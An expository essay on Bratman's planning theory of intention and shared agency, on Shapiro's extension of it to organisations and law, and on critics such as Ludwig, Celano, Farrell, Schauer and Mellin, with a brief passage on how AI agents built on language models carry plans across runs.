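# Shared Plans, the Planning Theory of Law, and AI Agents in Joint Activity

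## Plans, intentions and acting together

Shared agency is the philosophical term for acting together, as people do when they cook a meal, sing a duet, run a company or maintain a legal system. One of the leading theories of it starts from plans. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, explained what planning does for a single person. He later argued that people act together when their individual plans interlock in a particular way. Scott Shapiro, a philosopher of law at Yale, extended the idea to organisations and law. The same questions now arise for AI agents, software systems that take actions towards a goal and often divide up work with people or other such systems. An AI agent may be a participant in a plan, or it may only be good at forecasting what the participants will do, and telling the two apart takes some care even with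 humans.

Discussions of acting together usually start with a walk. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) describes two people walking down Fifth Avenue together while a stranger walks alongside them. All three keep roughly the same pace and avoid collisions. Only the first two are walking together, although a film of the pavement might not show the difference. In a similar case from the philosopher John Searle, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* entry, rain starts and people scattered about a park all run to the one shelter. On another day, a dance troupe makes exactly the same movements in the same park as a performance. Searle concluded that the difference must lie in what the people intend.

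Before turning to intentions, Bratman argues that the game-theoretic idea of a Nash equilibrium is not enough to explain walking together. People are in a Nash equilibrium when each does best by their own preferences, given what the others are doing. The stranger can be in equilibrium with the other two, even with everyone's aims and actions out in the open, because the stranger has somewhere to go, adjusts to avoid a collision, and knows that the other two are doing the same.

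Gilbert (1990) argued in *Walking Together* that adding a common goal does not close the gap either. She imagines Jack Smith falling into step beside Sue Jones on a road, each hoping the other will stay. As long as neither knows the other's hope, they are plainly not on a walk together. Suppose instead that they have told each other. If Jack then drifts ahead, Sue can predict that he will slow down once he notices, since he wants to stay with her. But Gilbert thinks Sue has no standing to rebuke him, as she could if they were walking together. Gilbert's remedy is a joint commitment, which people make together and none of them can cancel alone. Bratman agrees that the equilibrium picture leaves out too much, but he looks for a less demanding answer and finds it in the ordinary intentions of individuals.

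### What an intention does for one person

On a common view, intention is just a combination of desire and belief. Someone who raises an arm intending to hail a cab wants a cab, believes that raising an arm will bring one, and raises it for that reason. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, starts instead with intentions about the future and asks why people form them when they could wait and decide at the moment of action. His first answer is that people often have too little time or attention to deliberate at that moment, so it helps to decide beforehand and let the decision stand. His second is that people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, which is hard to do with someone who has decided nothing in advance.

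His example is a trip home. He is staying at a hotel and, some days ahead, intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles whether he will fly on Sunday but raises the question of how to get to the airport, which he can leave open for now. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he rules it out without comparing it with the alternatives, because he has arranged to see an old friend that afternoon. He weighs speed against cost only for the two remaining options, a cab and a bus, both of which leave after the meeting. He also does not readily reconsider the intention to fly. His spouse is planning to meet him on arrival, and that plan would be useless if he decided afresh every morning whether to come.

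Three norms of rationality go with these roles. *Consistency* requires that all of a person's plans be possible together, given what he believes, so he cannot rationally plan both to take the afternoon limousine and to see his friend. *Means-end coherence* requires him to fill in the plan in time. Plans are normally partial, so on Thursday he may have no idea how he will reach the airport, but he violates this norm if he still has no idea at the last moment when he could set out. *Stability* requires him not to reconsider the flight without a reason, such as relevant new information.

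Unlike intentions, desires can conflict without any need to resolve the conflict, and wanting something does not by itself oblige anyone to work out how to get it. Desires also cannot always determine a choice. Bratman points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that people sometimes settle on one of several options they find equally attractive, and that this choice then guides what they do next.

The contrast between intention and belief matters more for what follows. Suppose you merely expect to be on a plane on Sunday evening. If you get a better offer that would keep you on the ground, your expectation gives you no reason to refuse, so you accept and revise the expectation. If you *intend* to be on the plane, the intention itself counts against the offer. Intending to do something also requires you to decide how to do it, whereas merely expecting to do it does not. In Bratman's example, a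 socially awkward person who believes they will offend somebody at a party does not therefore have to decide how.

Stability is the most debatable of the norms, because sticking to a plan can look like stubbornness. Donald Davidson, another philosopher of action, compared an intention to an interim report, a judgment on present information that carries no special weight once the information changes. Bratman thinks an intention carries more weight than that. Say that you have decided on the theatre over a piano concert. At the door you find that the tickets cost more than you thought, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. If you reconsidered, you might reasonably choose the quartet. But reconsidering takes time, and you would probably have to rearrange other things you had planned around the theatre. If the gain from switching wouldn't make up for that time and trouble, you do better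 to go in. It can therefore be reasonable to act on a plan that you would reasonably have dropped if you had reconsidered. But someone who learns that the plan has become impossible has to think again.

People seldom calculate any of this. They rely on habits about when to reconsider, and Bratman judges a particular refusal to reconsider by whether the habit behind it is beneficial in the long run. He restricts that test for reflective human beings because he wants to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, keeping to a rule because it is the rule. In the same 1992 paper, he conjectured that the unrestricted test might be right for an artificial planner with limited resources. The designer of such a machine chooses its habits of reconsideration from outside and may have good reason to make it stick to its plans.

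### Building a shared intention

Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, uses an example to explain how Bratman gets from here to acting together. Shapiro and his neighbour both cooked dinner one night, but Shapiro cooked together with his wife and not with his neighbour, because only he and his wife shared an intention to cook. He and the neighbour would not have been cooking together even if the neighbour had made the same dish in the same kitchen at the same time.

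Bratman first asks what a shared intention is for, and then which attitudes would serve that purpose. He gives it three roles. It coordinates what the two people do, so that they make different parts of the meal. It coordinates what they plan, so that he arranges to buy the vegetables if he knows that she is not going to. It also frames their bargaining. If they disagree about what to have for dinner, they still take it as settled that they are cooking it together, and they leave tomorrow's breakfast out of the discussion. As with the flight, norms come with these roles. A couple who share the intention but end up with two desserts have gone wrong by a standard they themselves accept.

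Bratman looks to the attitudes of the two cooks to play these roles, and sees no need to posit a mind belonging to the couple as such. Shapiro shows that it isn't enough for each cook to intend to do their own part. In his example, one cook intends to make the side dish, the other intends to bake a cake, and both succeed, but there is no main course. Neither was under any rational pressure to make sure there was one. If instead each intends *that they cook dinner*, the missing main course is a problem for both, as the missing ride to the airport was for the traveller, because means-end coherence now applies to the whole meal.

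An intention of this kind raises two worries. The first is that it may look circular to explain acting together by an intention that "we cook", if cooking together is already part of what "we cook" means. Bratman answers by taking the words in a neutral sense. In that sense, Shapiro and his neighbour "cooked dinner last night" even if each was at his own stove, and someone who heard only that sentence could not tell whether they had cooked jointly. The neutral sense is enough for Bratman because his remaining conditions supply the jointness. The second worry is that nobody seems able to settle what somebody else will do, so intending *our* cooking looks like overreach. Bratman's reply depends on when one person may count on another.

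Suppose you intend that the two of you cook dinner, and you bring this about by taking hold of your partner's hands and using them to chop the vegetables and stir the wok. What you intended has happened, in the neutral sense, but your partner has not exercised any agency. Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* gives a rougher example, in which two people each intend that they travel to Boston together, and each plans to do it by throwing the other into the trunk of a car. To exclude such cases, we need to add that each of you intends that you cook *by way of the other's intention* that you cook, as well as your own. Bratman calls intentions that refer to each other in this way interlocking.

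You can still cheat, though. Your partner has measured out water to deglaze the pan (loosen the browned bits with liquid), but you would rather use wine. While your partner is looking elsewhere, you replace the water with wine, and your partner unwittingly pours it in. Both of you intended that the two of you cook, and those intentions led to dinner, but your partner did not plan to use wine. The missing element concerns sub-plans, the more detailed plans with which each person fills in the general one. Sub-plans *mesh* when they can all be carried out together. They need not be the same, and one cook may have no view on how the other slices an onion. But the plans to deglaze with water and with wine do not mesh, and neither do those of the two house painters in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of whom means to paint the whole house green and the other purple.

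When two people cook together, Bratman also requires each to intend that they do so by way of sub-plans that mesh. Because the condition is about what they intend, two cooks whose sub-plans clash can still share an intention if both are prepared to resolve the clash by talking, bargaining or giving way. Two cooks whose plans fit by luck do not meet the condition if neither would do anything to restore the fit. Their reasons do not have to mesh. Two people can paint a house together even if one wants it painted because the paint is chipping and the other because the colour is awful.

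It is less clear how far down the mesh has to go. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a review of Bratman's 2014 book by Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher broadly on Bratman's side, offers some test cases. Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, but they miscommunicate, and Jake starts some way from where Sue expects. The house still gets painted, and surely they painted it together, although their sub-plans did not mesh completely. At the other extreme, two mafiosi from rival families each have orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Their sub-plans mesh perfectly until both arrive at a deserted parking lot, but they share no intention to go to New York. Even some sabotage seems compatible with acting together. Ludwig also mentions siblings who work on something together while one slyly undercuts the other to avoid being outshone, but never enough to spoil the result. By that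 standard, even the wine looks less decisive, since most people would say that a couple who cheat a little over the sauce have still cooked dinner together. Bratman can leave the line blurred because he claims only that an intention to mesh all the way down is enough.

The remaining element is *common knowledge*. Roughly, each person knows of these intentions, each knows that the other knows, and so on. In practice, this is all out in the open between them. Shapiro's reason for requiring it is that nobody would say two people intended to cook together if one of them had no idea that the other intended it. The conditions for sharing an intention to cook dinner are then the following.

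1. Each of us intends that we cook dinner.
2. Each of us intends that we cook dinner because of both these intentions, and by way of sub-plans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between us.

Bratman later added another condition, that each person's intention persists, other things equal, if and only if the other's does. Bratman lists several sources of this dependence. Two people who intend to go to Boston together may not enjoy going alone, may need each other's help to board the plane, or may have exchanged promises.

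Ludwig doubts that common knowledge and mutual dependence belong in the definition at all. He describes four people whose flats open on to one courtyard and who are all rehearsing the national anthem for an audition. Each knows that the other three sing it at six with the windows open, but does not know that they know the same of everyone else. Each decides to join in, intending that the four of them sing it together. They do, but they do not sing it together intentionally. Ludwig thinks this is because each singer's plan does not treat the others as sharing in it, which the interlocking of intentions already requires, so the case does not show that common knowledge is needed. He then imagines a group in a desperate situation whose members have the right interlocking intentions but little confidence in success or in one another's staying power. They go ahead and succeed. Ludwig suggests that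 they did so together and intentionally, in which case common knowledge cannot be part of what made it so. He compares adding it to conditions that already suffice with adding that everyone wears an orange hat.

Ludwig concedes that this is an overstatement, because common knowledge, unlike the hats, keeps the arrangement stable. It also seems hard to fulfil the third of Bratman's roles without common knowledge, since two people can hardly bargain about how to cook together unless both openly understand that they are cooking together. So Ludwig's objection has force against common knowledge as part of the bare minimum, but much less against it as part of a shared intention that is to guide planning over any length of time.

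Shapiro states Bratman's conditions for shared intention with "if and only if", but Bratman no longer claims that they are necessary. According to the course notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, he offered them in 1992 as both necessary and sufficient, but withdrew the claim of necessity in 1997 because different arrangements might realise shared intention in different cases. He now speaks of a "strategy of sufficiency". His aim was to show that acting together can be explained without group minds or a special kind of collective attitude, and sufficient conditions built from individuals' plans are enough to show that. Butterfill (2025) goes further and holds that some cases of shared intention require a plural or aggregate subject, while others reduce to individuals. Two AI agents that lack one of the listed conditions may therefore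 still be acting together. To show that they are not, one would have to show that nothing else in them coordinates their actions and planning or gives them a common basis for bargaining.

### From sharing an intention to acting together

Two people can share an intention to cook dinner together without ever cooking it. Their cooking is what Bratman calls a shared intentional activity only if the shared intention leads to it through *mutual responsiveness*, both in planning and in action. While planning, each keeps track of the other's sub-plans and adjusts to them, or tries to persuade the other to adjust. While carrying out the plan, each keeps track of what the other is doing.

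Shapiro illustrates the second with a duet. Singers ordinarily listen to each other, and each comes in when the other has reached the right bar. But two singers could instead agree beforehand on the exact time of every entry, and each could then sing by looking at a watch. Bratman calls this prepackaged cooperation. On his account, the singers worked out the schedule together, but their singing was not a shared activity, since each was following the schedule and would have carried on in the same way if the other had fainted.

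Ludwig's examples put some pressure on this strong verdict. A team of saboteurs may agree to make no contact during the mission, because contact would give them away, and synchronised divers have no time to adjust to one another in the air. It seems odd to deny that the saboteurs blew up the bridge together. Again Bratman can reply that he has described one way of acting together, and Ludwig notes that Bratman concedes the point about responsiveness. The two kinds of duet still differ considerably when things go wrong, because prepackaged cooperation works only as well as its schedule.

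The stranger on Fifth Avenue also responds to others, making room when they swerve, but the companions adjust to each other for the sake of the walk they are taking together. Bratman explains why this aim constrains each of them, and this is probably the most important step in his theory because it introduces no new social norm. Suppose that you and I share an intention to travel to Boston, and that you cannot manage your luggage. I intend that we both get there through your intention and efforts. Your getting on the plane is thus part of what I intend, so means-end coherence, the same norm that sent the traveller looking for a cab, puts me under pressure to carry a suitcase. Consistency rules out my doing anything that would stop you from playing your part. And because your intention will last only if mine does, I have a reason to keep mine as long as I want us to arrive. Leaving you behind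 with your bags would be irrational by the standards of my own plan, and it may be wrong in other ways too.

How much participants must be willing to help one another depends on the case. In his early work, Bratman used the term "shared cooperative activity" only for activity that includes a commitment to mutual support. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, reports that Bratman weakened this requirement to a willingness to help in at least some of the circumstances that might arise. Two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, fall below that level if they sing a duet while making it clear that neither will help if the other falters. Ludwig and Bratman both count this as singing together intentionally, but not as a model of cooperation.

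The people in these examples carry their plans in their heads from one day to the next, but an AI agent does not do this in the same way. Present-day agents are usually built around a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce further text in response to the text it receives. The text it receives on a given occasion is its context, which includes the instructions, the messages so far and the model's own earlier output. Because the model only produces text, an ordinary program around it runs tools such as a web search, a code editor or an email account. The program gives the model a list of these tools, and when the model's output contains a request to use one, the program runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it. Training does not normally continue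 during the loop, so the model is the same after a task as before it, and everything particular to the task is in the context or in whatever the tools have changed. The context has a maximum length, and in long tasks the program may cut or summarise the older parts. When the run ends, the context is lost unless the program stores it. The only information that lasts is what has been written down outside the model, in files, a task list, a log of messages, or notes that some systems keep as a memory and load at the start of the next run. If an agent agrees on Monday to cook on Thursday, the agreement will be available in Thursday's run only if the program puts a record of it back into the context or the agent looks it up.

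## Law as a shared plan: Shapiro's theory

Two people cooking dinner can keep most of the plan in their heads and settle the rest by talking. In an army, a government or a large company, some people give orders to others, most never meet, and many don't much care whether the project they work on succeeds. Shapiro calls this "massively shared agency" and argues that Bratman's conditions do not cover it. He thinks a small adjustment is enough to allow for orders, but to allow for indifference and large numbers, he changes the account of what people share when they act together. He later explained law in the same terms.

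### Captain and crew

Shapiro imagines some friends who decide to sail from New York to Nova Scotia. Their one previous trip together went badly. They could not coordinate in storms, which put all of them in danger, and they lost time deciding whether to stop in Maine because nobody had a strong preference. For the second trip they make one of the group captain. They still seem to be sailing together, since they chose a captain in order to do it better. Yet Bratman requires each participant to intend that their sub-plans mesh, and under a captain only the crew seem to adjust their plans to fit.

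Shapiro replies that the captain needs her sub-plans to mesh with the crew's as much as anyone does. If she plans to dock in Maine while the crew prepare for Nova Scotia, her own plan fails too. Like any of them, she can change her plan to suit the others or persuade them to change theirs. But she can also give an order, intending each crew member to adopt what she has ordered as a sub-plan and to change any other sub-plans that conflict with it. After that, it is inappropriate for the crew to bargain.

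From this he derives an analysis of authority within a joint activity J. He calls this authority "J-authority", though "planning authority" is plainer. The captain has planning authority over a crew member under these conditions.

1. The captain intends the crew member to adopt the content of her directives as sub-plans, and to revise their other sub-plans to mesh with the directives.
2. The crew member intends to do so.
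3. Both intentions are common knowledge between them.

The intentions of Bratman's two cooks interlock as those of equals, whereas those of captain and crew interlock "vertically", in Shapiro's word.

These conditions can be met even if the captain is incompetent or the group's purpose is bad. Bank robbers can have a leader with planning authority, although Shapiro denies that they have any good reason to help with the robbery. But a robber who intends to do as the leader says and then ignores an instruction is acting against his own intention. The norm of stability also requires him to keep his intention to defer unless he has a good reason to reconsider it. The captain may be "a nitwit", in which case the crew's mistake was to submit to her in the first place. Submitting makes sense when she knows more than they do and they can trust her, or when deferring saves effort without causing too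 many errors. In a joint activity, it also greatly reduces the need for negotiation.

Shapiro drops one of Bratman's requirements, mutual responsiveness in action. Sailors with a captain may watch her instead of one another, and if her orders are detailed enough, their sailing starts to resemble the duet whose singers time their parts by their watches instead of responding to each other.

In Shapiro's book *Legality* (2011), a head chef "adopts a plan" for a sous chef by telling him what to do. Celano (2012), in *Law, Plans and Practical Rationality*, objects that hierarchical planning of this kind is just giving orders. A plan in Bratman's sense guides the person who made it. If a stranger forms a plan about what you will do this afternoon, you can reasonably ask why you should care. Shapiro's answer is that the sous chef has accepted the hierarchy, so he adopts the content of the order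 as his own plan, revises his other plans to fit, and treats the order as if he had thought of it himself.

Celano finds this true but trivial, because people who have committed themselves are of course committed. But it lets Shapiro distinguish planning for people from ordering them about, provided that they have accepted the arrangement. Suppose the head chef wants the fish ready at eight. The sous chef works out when to start, keeps a burner free, and turns down a job that would get in the way. A robbery victim also does as he is told, but he does not fill in the robber's plan, and he will run if the robber looks away. Only the sous chef has adopted a sub-plan. Celano's objection still stands where people have not accepted the arrangement, and many people subject to law have not accepted it.

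### The alienated painters

Shapiro's main argument against Bratman's conditions concerns two hired painters. Abel wants his house painted and offers Baker $1,000 to do as he tells him. He makes Charlie the same offer, and both accept. Abel tells Baker to scrape off the old paint and Charlie to repaint the scraped surface. Charlie waits until Baker has scraped the front, paints it while Baker scrapes the back, and then paints the rest. Shapiro takes it that Baker and Charlie have intentionally painted the house together.

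Suppose that Charlie announces halfway through that he is quitting, and Baker replies that it makes no difference to him, since Abel will pay him anyway. If Baker had intended *that they paint the house*, means-end coherence would have put him under pressure to respond, perhaps by picking up the brush himself, telling Abel, or trying to talk Charlie into staying. He does none of this. Assuming that he is rational and sincere and has not changed his mind, he never had that intention. He intended only to do what Abel told him, which was to scrape. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, the two of them will still have painted the house together, even if they dislike Abel and would prefer his house to stay shabby.

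If Abel pays only when the whole house is finished, Baker has to care whether Charlie stays, and both men will intend that they paint the house, even if they dislike it. Bratman's account can handle that case because it allows people to share an intention for very different reasons. It does not cover cases in which a participant's own plan succeeds whether or not the joint project does, which are common in large organisations. Shapiro's example is the comic-strip office worker Dilbert, whom he imagines writing code for Microsoft on a salary that does not depend on whether the software is any good.

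Ordinary usage does not clearly rule out saying that the painters don't act together, and that Baker and Charlie just do two jobs for Abel, who uses them to get his house painted. But we would then have to say the same of most employees of most firms, and hardly anything a company does would count as something its staff do together. The example shows that Bratman's account leaves a common kind of joint activity unexplained, though it does not refute him, since he now offers his conditions only as sufficient.

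Shapiro also objects that Gilbert's joint commitment to act "as a body" requires too much of Baker and Charlie. The philosopher Christopher Kutz noticed the problem of alienation and required only that each participant intend to contribute to the joint activity. Shapiro thinks even this is too much, since Baker intends to scrape a wall for money. He knows his scraping will contribute to a painted house, but he isn't trying to contribute.

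Having many participants raises a separate difficulty, which stems from the worry that nobody can settle what somebody else will do. David Velleman, another philosopher of action, asked Bratman how it can still be partly up to you whether we paint the house if I have already decided that we will. Bratman answered that I can settle the matter through your free choice, as long as I can confidently predict that you will form the same intention once you know of mine. You can settle it in the same way, because you know that we will paint if you intend it and will not if you don't. Each of us then keeps the intention because the other does.

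In a larger group, the participants' intentions may not depend on one another in this way. Suppose Abel, Baker and Charlie plan a party, and each is happy to go ahead as long as one of the others helps. If Abel drops out, the party still happens, so the other two do not depend on him. Bratman could answer that they would then be planning something else, a party thrown by two. Shapiro accepts that this answer may work for three friends, but he does not think it can work for Microsoft. Most of Microsoft's employees do not know that most of the others exist, and nobody's intention can depend on the intention of a person they have never heard of.

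### When a group shares a plan

Neither painter intends that the house get painted, but Abel does. He divides the work so that the tasks fit together, and he settles any conflicts between the painters. Together, the three men's attitudes play the roles that Bratman gave to shared intention. They coordinate the painters' actions and plans and provide a way to resolve conflicts. Shapiro keeps Bratman's method of asking what a shared intention does, but concludes that other combinations of attitudes can play the same roles. He also broadens the bargaining role to include other ways of resolving conflicts, since an authority can resolve them with less effort. On his account, a group acts together intentionally when five conditions hold.

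1. The group has a shared plan for the activity.
2. Each member intentionally follows their own part of the plan.
3. The members resolve their conflicts about the activity peacefully and openly.
4. All of this is common knowledge.
5. The activity takes place because of the shared plan and because the members follow it.

Shapiro's theory depends on what makes a plan shared. People can follow the same plan without sharing it. Men who take off their hats in church are not normally performing together, unlike dancers in a chorus line who take off theirs. Shapiro gives two conditions for a group to share a plan.

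1. Someone designed the plan, at least in part, for the members of the group, so that they could engage in the joint activity.
2. The members accept the plan.

Abel's plan meets the design condition. He gave Baker the scraping to remove the old paint, and he put it before Charlie's work so that the new paint would go on bare wood. But a shared plan doesn't need a single designer. Abel might have hired the two men without telling them how to proceed. Baker picks up a scraper, Charlie says that in that case he will paint, and Baker is glad because he can't stand the fumes. The two now share a plan they made themselves, although each chose his part unilaterally.

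The designer need not intend that the group succeed, either. Shapiro imagines asking his children to tidy the family room, making clear that it is only a request. Each child picks up toys to please him and hopes that the other won't, so as to look better by comparison. Neither child intends that they clean the room. Shapiro doesn't intend it either, because he only hopes, and does not believe, that his request will settle anything. Still, he says, the children clean the room together, because he made a plan for them and they followed it.

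To *accept* a plan, participants must commit to doing their own part and to letting the others do theirs. Charlie accepts Abel's plan if he is ready to paint and to let Baker scrape. If he took over the scraping because he thought he was better at it, he might speed up the work, but he would be departing from the plan. Participants can accept their own part by intending to do particular things they know the plan requires, or by intending to do whatever it turns out to require. A new employee who doesn't yet know what the job involves can therefore accept the plan, as long as they could find out what it says about their own work and the people they are likely to deal with.

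People may accept a plan only down to some level of detail. Charlie may be willing to let Baker scrape but not to let him have the ladder for the next hour. The two then share a plan about who scrapes and who paints, but they may have to argue about the ladder later. In the extreme case, the whole shared plan may be "we paint the house". Shapiro thinks Bratman's theory describes cases near this extreme. When the participants have to work out the rest of the plan themselves, each must intend that they paint the house, because otherwise nothing would push them to finish the planning. When Abel does the planning, the painters don't need that intention.

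In a large group some members will always be lazy, rebellious or corrupt, so Shapiro requires only that most members accept the plan. He deliberately leaves "most" vague. Strictly speaking, those who do not accept the plan are not acting together with the rest. He also allows that people who share a plan may not be *working together* in the everyday sense. An AT&T bookkeeper in Omaha and an AT&T line installer in Los Angeles may know nothing of each other. The masons who laid the first bricks of the cathedral of Saint John the Divine, in New York, finished long before the current masons started. Shapiro prefers to say that the people in each case *participate* in one project.

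### From captains to offices

The analysis of the captain's authority does not carry over directly to an organisation of this size. A worker still has a boss even if he has no intention of listening to her. And if authority rests on the crew's intention to follow one particular person, it ends when that person leaves, and the crew have to negotiate a replacement, though they wanted a captain partly to avoid such negotiations. Shapiro suggests that they instead accept a plan which makes a captain of whoever meets some test, such as being the most experienced sailor or having the birthday nearest the day of departure. The captaincy is then an office, like the presidency of the United States, which stays the same when one president replaces another. The crew can also agree that an officeholder's orders remain in force after the officeholder leaves, just as a new president has to repeal an old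 order and cannot simply ignore it.

Offices make authority much less dependent on anyone's state of mind. A legislator may vote for a bill tactically, hoping it will fail. If it passes, it is still law, because the other participants accept a plan that gives the vote that effect. Likewise, a bank manager's stamp approves a loan whatever the manager intends. Most participants must still accept the plan that creates the office, but no particular person has to intend anything, whether they hold the office or are under it. The drawback is that a person who does not accept the plan may be subject to an authority without being irrational to disobey it.

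### The first legal authority

Shapiro noted at the end of his paper that the account did not yet fit law. Judges and legislators may share a plan for making and applying law, but ordinary citizens neither make nor apply it, yet officials still claim authority over them. He suggested that the officials' shared plan might confer this authority too, and developed the idea in *Legality*.

Shapiro's book centers on a chicken-and-egg problem he calls the possibility puzzle. Only someone with legal power can make a legal rule, but only a legal rule can give someone legal power. Schauer (2010), in *The Best Laid Plans*, gives the American example that Congress gets its authority from the Constitution, but it is not obvious where the Constitution gets its authority.

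*On the Value of Jurisprudence* (Farrell 2011), a review of the book, describes the traditional ways of stopping this regress and the problem with each. Natural lawyers trace legal authority back to morality, which nobody had to enact, but they have trouble explaining how a wicked regime can have law, as the Soviet Union surely did. Legal positivists trace it back to social facts, meaning facts about what people do and think. But a legal obligation looks like an ought, and under David Hume's principle, no conclusion about what *ought* to be follows from premises about what *is*.

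Shapiro is a positivist, as was H. L. A. Hart, whose positivist theory is the best known. Hart thought that a legal system rests on a practice among its officials, who regularly treat certain things as making a rule valid (in Britain, enactment by the Queen in Parliament) and criticise departures from the practice. No earlier law has to authorise them to do this. Shapiro objects that a practice is something people do, whereas a rule is a standard for what they should do, and that many regular practices produce no rule. He turns instead to plans, because he thinks people can create them without prior authority and still be subject to the standards they set.

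Farrell retells the story Shapiro uses to make the case. Some friends who like to cook form a club, which becomes a catering company with hired staff who do not share the founders' enthusiasm. The friends sell their shares for a fortune and move to an uninhabited island in the South Pacific. At first they hunt and gather, and small groups plan as the need arises. Then winter brings a shortage of food. They take up farming and create private property to stop people living off the work of others, and both measures work only if they cover the whole island. Farming leads to trade, and trade leads to disputes. Everyone is willing to do the right thing, but they cannot agree on what it is, and there are too many people to settle each case by consensus. So they adopt a *master plan*, which assigns some people to make plans for the island and others to apply them, and turns these jobs into offices.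 Shapiro concludes that the island now has a legal system and that the master plan is its constitution.

The islanders never needed legal permission to adopt their plans. People can adopt plans because they are creatures who plan. Once they do, they are subject to norms such as consistency and means-end coherence. As Celano explains, these norms are on Shapiro's view valid principles of rationality that nobody had to create, so the regress stops there. The master plan also doesn't have to be a good one, since people can adopt bad plans, and the islanders might have handed everything to a dictator.

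Some critics doubt that there was a puzzle to solve. Stefan Sciaraffa, in *The Ineliminability of Hartian Social Rules* (2011), argues that Shapiro shifts between different senses of his key terms, and that the puzzle disappears if one uses them consistently. Mellin (2023), in *The Unplanned Nature of Law*, explains that for Sciaraffa the customary rules at the bottom of a legal system, unlike legal rules, do not need to be validated. She also cites Brian Leiter, who thinks that legal power often arises by accident from a custom that was not yet legal. These objections are good ones if Shapiro needs Hart to have failed, but Schauer suggests that he does not. Hart was content to observe that officials accept some ultimate rule, while Shapiro asks why they would want one, a reasonable question even if Hart's account is sound as far as it goes.

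According to Farrell's summary, a legal system exists when these social facts obtain.

1. The master plan sets up a public, impersonal and hierarchical activity of planning for the community.
2. Most of the officials whom the master plan designates accept it.
3. The community normally abides by the plans that officials make under it.

A rule can be law in several ways, according to a passage from *Legality* quoted in the online magazine Berfrois. It may be part of the master plan. Officials may have made it in accordance with the master plan, which then requires them to apply it. Or it may be what Shapiro calls a plan-like norm, such as a custom, which nobody created to guide conduct but which the master plan requires officials to apply.

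On the island, planning settled disputes that were moral as well as practical, and Shapiro builds this into the definition of law. He thinks that some communities face many serious moral problems whose solutions are complex, contentious or arbitrary, that custom, persuasion and promises cannot deal with these problems well enough, and that the aim of law is to make up for this. Law need not achieve its aim, and *The Planning Theory and Natural Law* (2015) takes this distinction between aiming and succeeding to be what separates his view from natural law. Schauer objects that, on this view, Nazi Germany had law because its rulers had a moral aim of a sort, however monstrous, while the Philippines under Marcos and Zaire under Mobutu apparently had none because their rulers wanted only to enrich themselves. Shapiro could answer that the aim belongs to the institution, as its officials publicly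 present it, and that a dictator's private motives do not alter it. Most real kleptocracies would then have law, but one that made no pretence of serving anybody else would not.

Shapiro also argues that officials must be able to identify the law without first answering the moral question it was meant to answer for them. Similarly, you should not have to work out whether Mexico is a good idea to know whether you are planning to spend the winter holiday there, because the plan was supposed to settle that. Celano, following Jeremy Waldron, thinks that this argument proves less than Shapiro wants. A plan can settle one moral question and deliberately leave another to the judgment of whoever carries it out. For Shapiro, how far it should do so depends partly on how much the planners trust that person.

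### What officials adopt and what subjects do

Only the condition about officials requires acceptance. In Shapiro's island example, the few planners share the master plan, but the islanders as a whole do not. The islanders happen to approve of the plan, but the legal system would exist even if they hated it.

If a tax clerk thinks the tax unjust and does the job only for the salary, she is an alienated participant, like Baker. But she has accepted a part in the plan, so she assesses what people owe according to the rules, and she leaves it to the legislature to change the rates and to the courts to hear appeals. If she quietly lets off people she likes, she acts against a plan that she has made her own. A taxpayer need not have accepted anything. He may pay from conviction, habit or fear of an audit. If the audits stop and he stops paying, he breaks the law, but he does not contradict any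 plan of his. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called someone who cares only about the penalties the "bad man". Celano quotes Shapiro's admission that no one can criticise the bad man as irrational for disobeying the law, because he does not accept it.

So it is unclear for whom laws are plans. Celano finds support in the book for two workable answers. Laws might be plans only for officials, or for anyone who accepts them. Either way, he argues, Shapiro has to give up the claim that laws simply *are* plans, because a law against murder also applies to people who have not accepted it.

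Restricting the claim to officials fits Shapiro's conditions best. It agrees with the end of his earlier paper, where a citizen's subjection to law consists in officials accepting a plan that treats him as a subject, together with general conformity among citizens. Shapiro can also say that citizens who accept the law relate to it much as the sous chef relates to the head chef. For everyone else, a statute is a plan that other people have made about them. Celano is right that this is less than Shapiro promises in the book, but it still explains how officials hold a legal system together.

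With this restriction, the theory of plans does not explain why the rest of the community conforms, which matters a good deal if conforming is all they need to do. Shapiro's island needs no punishments because the islanders accept the plan and abide by it, and he infers that sanctions are not essential to law. Schauer grants that law without force is conceivable, but he replies that almost every actual legal system relies on force, and that a theory confined to essential features will miss something important about these systems.

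Shapiro also has to explain how the bad man can truly say that he has a *legal obligation* to pay his taxes. He proposes that the man is reporting what he ought to do from the law's point of view, without endorsing that point of view. Farrell objects that by the same reasoning the victim of a robbery has a "gunman-obligation" to hand over her money. Shapiro could reply that law, unlike robbery, has a moral aim, but as we have seen, that claim is disputed. Whether accepting a plan can put anyone under a genuine obligation is a separate question.

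### Is law too unplanned to be a plan?

Mellin gives the most thorough criticism and rejects the theory altogether. She divides the theory into three claims: that legal organisations are organisations for social planning, that legal activity is social planning, and that legal rules are plans or plan-like norms.

Her complaint about organisations is partly about method. Shapiro says we must understand legal organisations before we can understand the rules they produce, but he builds the theory on legal activity and infers the nature of the organisations from that. She concludes that he never adequately explains what they are. He could reply that a group of people who accept a plan dividing up the work of planning for others is already an organisation, and that the order of explanation does not matter. This seems a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it does little to explain how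 legal organisations differ from others that plan for people.

Mellin thinks that Bratman's theory is the wrong foundation for explaining how legal organisations carry out legal activity, and that the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's account of group action is more promising. A simpler objection is that much of the work of legal institutions does not look like planning. Brian Tamanaha, whom Mellin cites, describes courts as organisations for processing cases. Shapiro answers that applying a plan is part of the activity of planning, so a court that gets through hundreds of routine cases is still taking part. This answer is consistent, but it stretches the word "planning", and a critic may feel that the word has come to mean whatever legal officials do.

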